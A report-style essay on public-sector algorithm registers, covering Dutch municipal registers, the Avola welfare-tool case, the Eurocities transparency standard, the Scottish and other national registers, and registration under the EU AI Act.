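The watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. Public bodies chose what to disclose, and interviewees complained that the registers' purpose had become so vague that nobody could tell whether they were working. One warned that a register would become a "token gesture" without the money and commitment to keep it up to date. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) says Nieuwenhuizen's paper also reported that only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. By 5 June 2026, the share with no entries had fallen to 43%, or 148 of the 342 municipalities on the national dashboard.

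Nieuwenhuizen was more positive about what happened inside the public bodies. Before civil servants can register a system, they have to think about why they need it, its legal basis and how they control the risks. She called this a potential "disciplining effect" and concluded that registers were not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". In 2020, Ger Baron had described a similar effect in Amsterdam, saying that publication kept the city's code clean.

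This gives Floridi some support, but the evidence comes from interviews, and at least one interviewee was only predicting that the effect would carry over to algorithms. Nobody has compared how departments behave with and without a register. The benefit may also come from filling in the form rather than from the thought of being watched, in which case an internal form would work nearly as well.

Voluntary registration is a further problem for his claim, because an official who worries about being watched can leave a system out of the register instead of improving it. In Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), Dutch civil society groups complained that government bodies treated transparency about algorithms as a risk instead of a core value. Officials with that attitude most need watching, and they have the strongest reason not to register their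 systems.

### What a watchdog can do with an entry

If residents rarely read registers, people who act for them might do so instead. An ombudsman, for example, mediates when someone can't settle a dispute with the city. Based on her study, Nieuwenhuizen recommends that governments write registers for such intermediaries if they want outsiders to hold them to account.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how far an entry would take them. They worked with four staff members of an unnamed Dutch city, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The group studied the register entry for Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. It does not learn from data.

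The researchers used the group's comments to work out how a mistake might get past every safeguard. Their case is hypothetical, but each step uses something they found out about the city:

- An applicant's official record is out of date, so Avola wrongly advises that she isn't eligible. The city stresses in the entry that a caseworker makes the final decision. It doesn't mention the pressures on the caseworker, who may have to justify any departure from the advice to quality control staff.
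- She complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker who handled her application. The city keeps no error statistics for Avola, so nobody may notice that other people have had the same problem.
- She turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the city checked that Avola applies the law correctly. The city's rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but not what they involved.
- A campaign group considers going to court, but the entry confirms only that the city carried out a privacy assessment and a rights assessment. It gives no findings.

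The researchers could read the rights assessment because city staff gave it to them, and they found no evidence of rights violations in it. However, the answer to the form's question about how the city measured Avola's errors was that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify. A city employee blamed such thin answers on a lack of expertise or resources.

One of the ombudsman's staff thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The ombudsman's office cared more about what had happened to the person than about how the system worked, while the civil society participants asked about the type of algorithm and who had carried out the assessments. So one page will not suit even all professionals. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors had similarly concluded in 2024 that it wasn't clear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

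Campaigners can request the missing documents under the Dutch open government law, but this is slow. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights organisation, asked the country's ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for a decision.

Some improvements would take fairly little work. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 34 registers in the EU by Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana, which recommended that public bodies explain any omission instead of leaving the field blank. They also suggest that an entry could give specialists more detail, without making the main page harder to read, by linking to a model card, a short technical document about how a model was built and how well it performs. For Smart Check, Amsterdam had already prepared much of this material and gave it to reporters as soon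 as they asked. It could have attached the same documents to the entry, along with a sentence on how the pilot ended.

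## What did the registers lead to in other governments and in EU law?

Public bodies in many countries have opened registers since 2020, but the evidence links only some of them to Helsinki, Amsterdam or Saidot. A network of European cities openly took Helsinki and Amsterdam as its model, Amsterdam helped shape the Dutch national register, and Scotland bought its register from Saidot. The British, Finnish and Canadian registers came later and have no known link to the two cities or the company.

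### The Algorithmic Transparency Standard

On 19 January 2023, Eurocities, a network of more than 200 larger European cities, published the Algorithmic Transparency Standard. The standard is an open data schema, a fixed list of fields that every entry must fill in. If cities use the same fields, readers can compare an entry from Sofia with one from Rotterdam, and software can move entries between registers.

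Seven municipalities developed the standard: Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia. They worked from "the example set by Amsterdam and Helsinki", according to the Eurocities press release *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which includes those two cities in its count of nine. The press release also credits an unnamed data expert, who tested the schema with city staff. It doesn't mention Saidot, and neither does *9 European cities set a common data algorithm register standard*, an account by a partner network, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. There is therefore no basis for crediting Saidot with a role in the standard, even though it supplied the platform for the registers that inspired it.

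The cities first decided what a register was for and what it had to do, then chose the fields. Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), the slides for a workshop that March, groups the fields under headings, most of which match something in the 2020 white paper.

| Group in the standard | Examples of fields | Nearest match among the white paper's eight kinds of information |
|---|---|---|
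| Basic information | Name, responsible organisation, department, contact email | Accountability |
| Use case | Decision-making process, goals, impact, risks, risk category | Purpose and impacts; risks |
| Data | Source data, training data, data bias, data protection assessment | Datasets; non-discrimination |
| Algorithm | Type of algorithm, methods and models, considered alternatives | Data processing |
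| Oversight | Performance monitoring, human intervention, objection procedure | Human oversight |

A sixth group holds metadata, which is information about the entry itself. Explainability is the only one of the white paper's eight items without an obvious place in these groups, though the slides give only examples of the fields.

Two of the additions address complaints about the first registers. A field for the objection procedure would help residents contest a decision, which most of the Amsterdam residents in the 2023 survey wanted to be able to do. A field for considered alternatives requires a city to record what else it could have done, which comes closer to addressing whether it should use the system at all. But a city can fill in both fields after it has decided to use the system.

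It is much less clear that anyone used the standard. Barcelona had the firmest plans. In *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), the Ajuntament de Barcelona promised that the model would come into operation that year. According to Wray's *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (2023), the city meant to start with its most sensitive systems, judged partly by how residents saw them. One example was a language-processing tool that supports social workers. Brussels was more hesitant. Its data officer was going to use the standard, but Tanguy De Lestre of the region's IT agency said of the next step that "it might be an algorithm register, it might be something else".

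There is no later evidence that either of them, or any of the other five, publishes entries in this format. Rotterdam has a register, but whether it follows the standard is unknown. Amsterdam now fills in the Dutch government's form instead. The cities that had tried registers told Wray about obstacles that included staff time, the difficulty of finding every algorithm already in use, and confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts, none of which a shared list of fields solves.

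### Scotland's register and Saidot

The Scottish Government promised a public AI register in March 2021. It looked for a supplier through CivTech, a programme in which companies compete to solve problems set by public bodies. The award notice, *How do we give the citizens of Scotland trust and agency* (Scottish Government, 2022), records nine bids and a contract with Saidot dated 10 March 2022, worth £199,551.67 before tax. Siivonen had not yet joined Saidot.

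The cost of the Scottish register is public, unlike that of the 2020 registers. In a 2024 reply to a freedom of information request, *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*, the Scottish Government gave the cost of the CivTech stage as £236,989 and its payments since then as £97,320, or about £334,000 in total. The reply also confirms that Saidot built and maintained the register.

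The Scottish AI Register opened in March 2023 with two entries, according to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 8*, a progress report on the national AI strategy. One described a tool to help disabled people use public services. The other came from the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, a public body in the child protection system, which was investigating whether AI could help keep children safe. The Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches* explains that the Administration's ideas ranged from scheduling hearings to supporting the decisions made in them. These are among the most sensitive uses of AI in the public sector, and the public could read about them while they were still being researched. Cath and Jansen had complained that Amsterdam's residents had no chance to learn about systems that early.

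Scotland clearly used Saidot's platform, but the evidence that it followed Helsinki is weaker. Its strategy mentions only "best practice around the world", and the launch announcement doesn't credit either city. However, the UK government's website describes the *Scottish AI Register* as "a window into" the AI systems in use, a phrase that looks borrowed. Helsinki had used almost the same words, which Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data* also quotes. Perhaps Saidot carried the wording from one client to the next.

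Registration was voluntary at first. In 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory, first for its own departments and then, in phases, for the rest of the public sector. The Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* presented this as a first for any part of the UK. The rule seems to be a ministerial instruction, not a law. It was still in place in March 2026, when Lochhead told a parliamentary committee that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector" (*New AI Strategy for Scotland update*, 2026). The Scottish Government's current guidance for officials, *Record your AI system*, extends the duty to systems that a public body is only considering.

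The Scottish register has had modest results so far. Greenberg, in *Scottish AI Alliance Highlights Ethical AI in Scotland*, reports that it had 22 use cases in the Scottish AI Alliance's report for 2024/25. In September 2025 someone asked the government for a list of the AI tools it was using or testing. The government refused in October, saying the information was scattered across departments and would cost more than £600 to collect (Scottish Government, 2026). It could not have given that answer if the register had been complete. Yet in December 2025 it answered a similar request by pointing to the register as its only central list.

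That second reply, the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), offers a partial explanation. Public bodies have to record AI that isn't "being centrally delivered", which apparently leaves out tools the government supplies to staff across departments. Ministers also had not finished extending the register across the public sector.

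It is unclear whether Saidot still runs Scotland's register. The Open Government Partnership's *Create a Public AI Register for Scotland*, an undated page on Scotland's open government commitments, mentions a procurement to renew the contract and a transfer of older entries "from the old to the new product", but it does not name a supplier.

### The Dutch national register

Amsterdam helped to shape the Dutch government's Algorithm Register and moved its own entries there in 2025. Saidot has no known connection to the national register, which was already running when Scotland's opened in March 2023, although the OECD's *Algorithm & AI Register* (2025) gives the Dutch register's starting year as 2024.

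The national register is now much larger than either city's register. On 5 June 2026, 194 municipalities had at least one entry, and other government bodies publish there too. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, counted 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and crime prediction. In 2021 Cath and Jansen expected systems like these to stay out of the city registers. Some police systems have since appeared in the national register, but the count doesn't show how many are missing.

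The Dutch national register shares the main weakness of the city registers. When Scotland launched its register, the Scottish AI Alliance reported that use of the Dutch one would become mandatory from 2025. The OECD still listed the Dutch register as non-binding in December 2025, and six months later many municipalities still had no entries in it.

### Britain, Kela and Canada

The British government has had an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that public bodies fill in and publish for each tool, since late 2021. The standard still had no legal force in 2024, when the Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* called for a statutory duty. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had found more than fifty automated tools by itself, largely through slow research and information requests. According to the Scottish Government, the standard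 became mandatory in January 2025, though that doesn't mean Parliament made it law. The available accounts of the standard's origin don't mention Helsinki, Amsterdam or Saidot.

Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, opened a register in February 2026 that covers all the AI it uses. Kela (2026) mentions neither Helsinki nor Saidot, though both the agency's register and the city's are full of chatbots with answers that staff wrote in advance. Kela's register also covers software that prepares the attachments to benefit claims and a language model that analyses customer feedback. By 2035 the agency wants to use AI as much as possible in deciding on benefits, so its later entries could matter much more.

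Canada published a trial register in November 2025 and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. Officials compiled its 409 entries from several existing sources. Each entry has 23 data categories, counting French and English versions separately, including the supplier, the system's status and its use of personal data. Scassa wanted a site that ordinary readers could search, with details of human oversight and links to impact assessments. The precedents she listed, from the Netherlands, Britain, Norway, France and the United States, were all national.

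The widest count comes from a survey for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that joined forces with the OECD in 2024. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, looked for online lists that give at least each system's name, its purpose and the public body using it. They report 83 lists in one passage and 75 active ones in another. The difference may be lists that were defunct or still planned, which the survey also collected. The total also includes lists that universities, campaigners and companies compiled about governments, so it overstates how many governments have chosen to be open. The survey found governments using such lists in 14 countries and the EU.

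The survey quotes the 2020 white paper when it explains what a register is for, so the ideas of Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio reached people who study registers. It doesn't trace who copied whom, and the effect of those ideas on the officials who set up registers is unclear.

### The EU database

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, creates a single EU-wide database. It makes registration a legal duty, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to decide on welfare benefits, choose job applicants or mark exams.

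Article 49 of the act divides the duty to register between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market or into service. A deployer must register its use only if it is a public authority, an EU institution or someone acting for one of them. A public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it.

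Most of the description comes from the provider, which enters the system's purpose, the data it uses, the basic logic by which it operates and its instructions for use. A city that buys a system adds much less:

- its own name and contact details, and those of the person filling in the form
- a link to the provider's entry
- a summary of what its fundamental rights impact assessment found
- a summary of its data protection impact assessment, where the law requires one.

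The last two would improve on entries like the one for Avola, which left out what the assessments had found. The instructions for use may also help, because the act requires them to state how accurate the system is, which the parking and holiday rental entries did not do.

Registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the EU database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The database will therefore hide some police algorithms that the public can find in the Dutch national register. Even in the closed section, deployers don't have to summarise their assessments. Systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply, go into national registers instead of the EU database.

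Providers can also argue that a system in a listed use isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but they still have to register it. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025, but the Parliament and the member states refused and agreed only to shorten the form, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the American law firm Cooley. Without the requirement, a provider could have kept its system out of the database by deciding privately that it wasn't high-risk.

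The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers "the bulk of" the duties in the chapter on high-risk systems. Registration belongs to that chapter, but neither law firm gives a separate date for it. It will most likely start in December 2027, since registration makes little sense before the other high-risk rules apply.

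Public authorities may have longer for older systems. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as a new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which seems too broad. Article 111 of the original act already set that date as the limit for systems in use before the main duties began. On this reading, a city that introduces a welfare algorithm in 2028 must register it straight away, but a city that was already using one when the duties began can wait until August 2030.

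### A city register next to the EU database

The database won't replace a city register, because it leaves out most of what a city would list. Helsinki can publish a page about a chatbot that recommends library books, but the AI Act doesn't require a city to register such a chatbot, only to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Probably none of the eight systems the two cities listed in 2020 would qualify for the database. Even Amsterdam's ranking of suspected holiday rentals concerns housing inspection, which isn't among the uses the Act lists.

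Smart Check probably would have qualified because it scored people applying for welfare. Amsterdam both developed and used it, so the city would have had to fill in the provider's and the deployer's parts. Avola is a harder case because, although it advises on who can receive benefits, a decision the list is meant to cover, it applies rules that people wrote and doesn't learn from data. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out such rules from its definition of AI. Amsterdam's broader word, "algorithm", covers such software.

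No evidence shows that the city registers led to the EU's compulsory database. The Commission proposed the database, which covers high-risk systems, as part of the AI Act in April 2021. This was less than seven months after Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their registers, so the registers could have had some influence. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena note that a Commission report recommended building a European register out of national and local ones, but that report came out in 2022, when the proposal was already public. By 2023 the coming law was influencing the cities, since Wray gave it as one reason why they needed a common standard.
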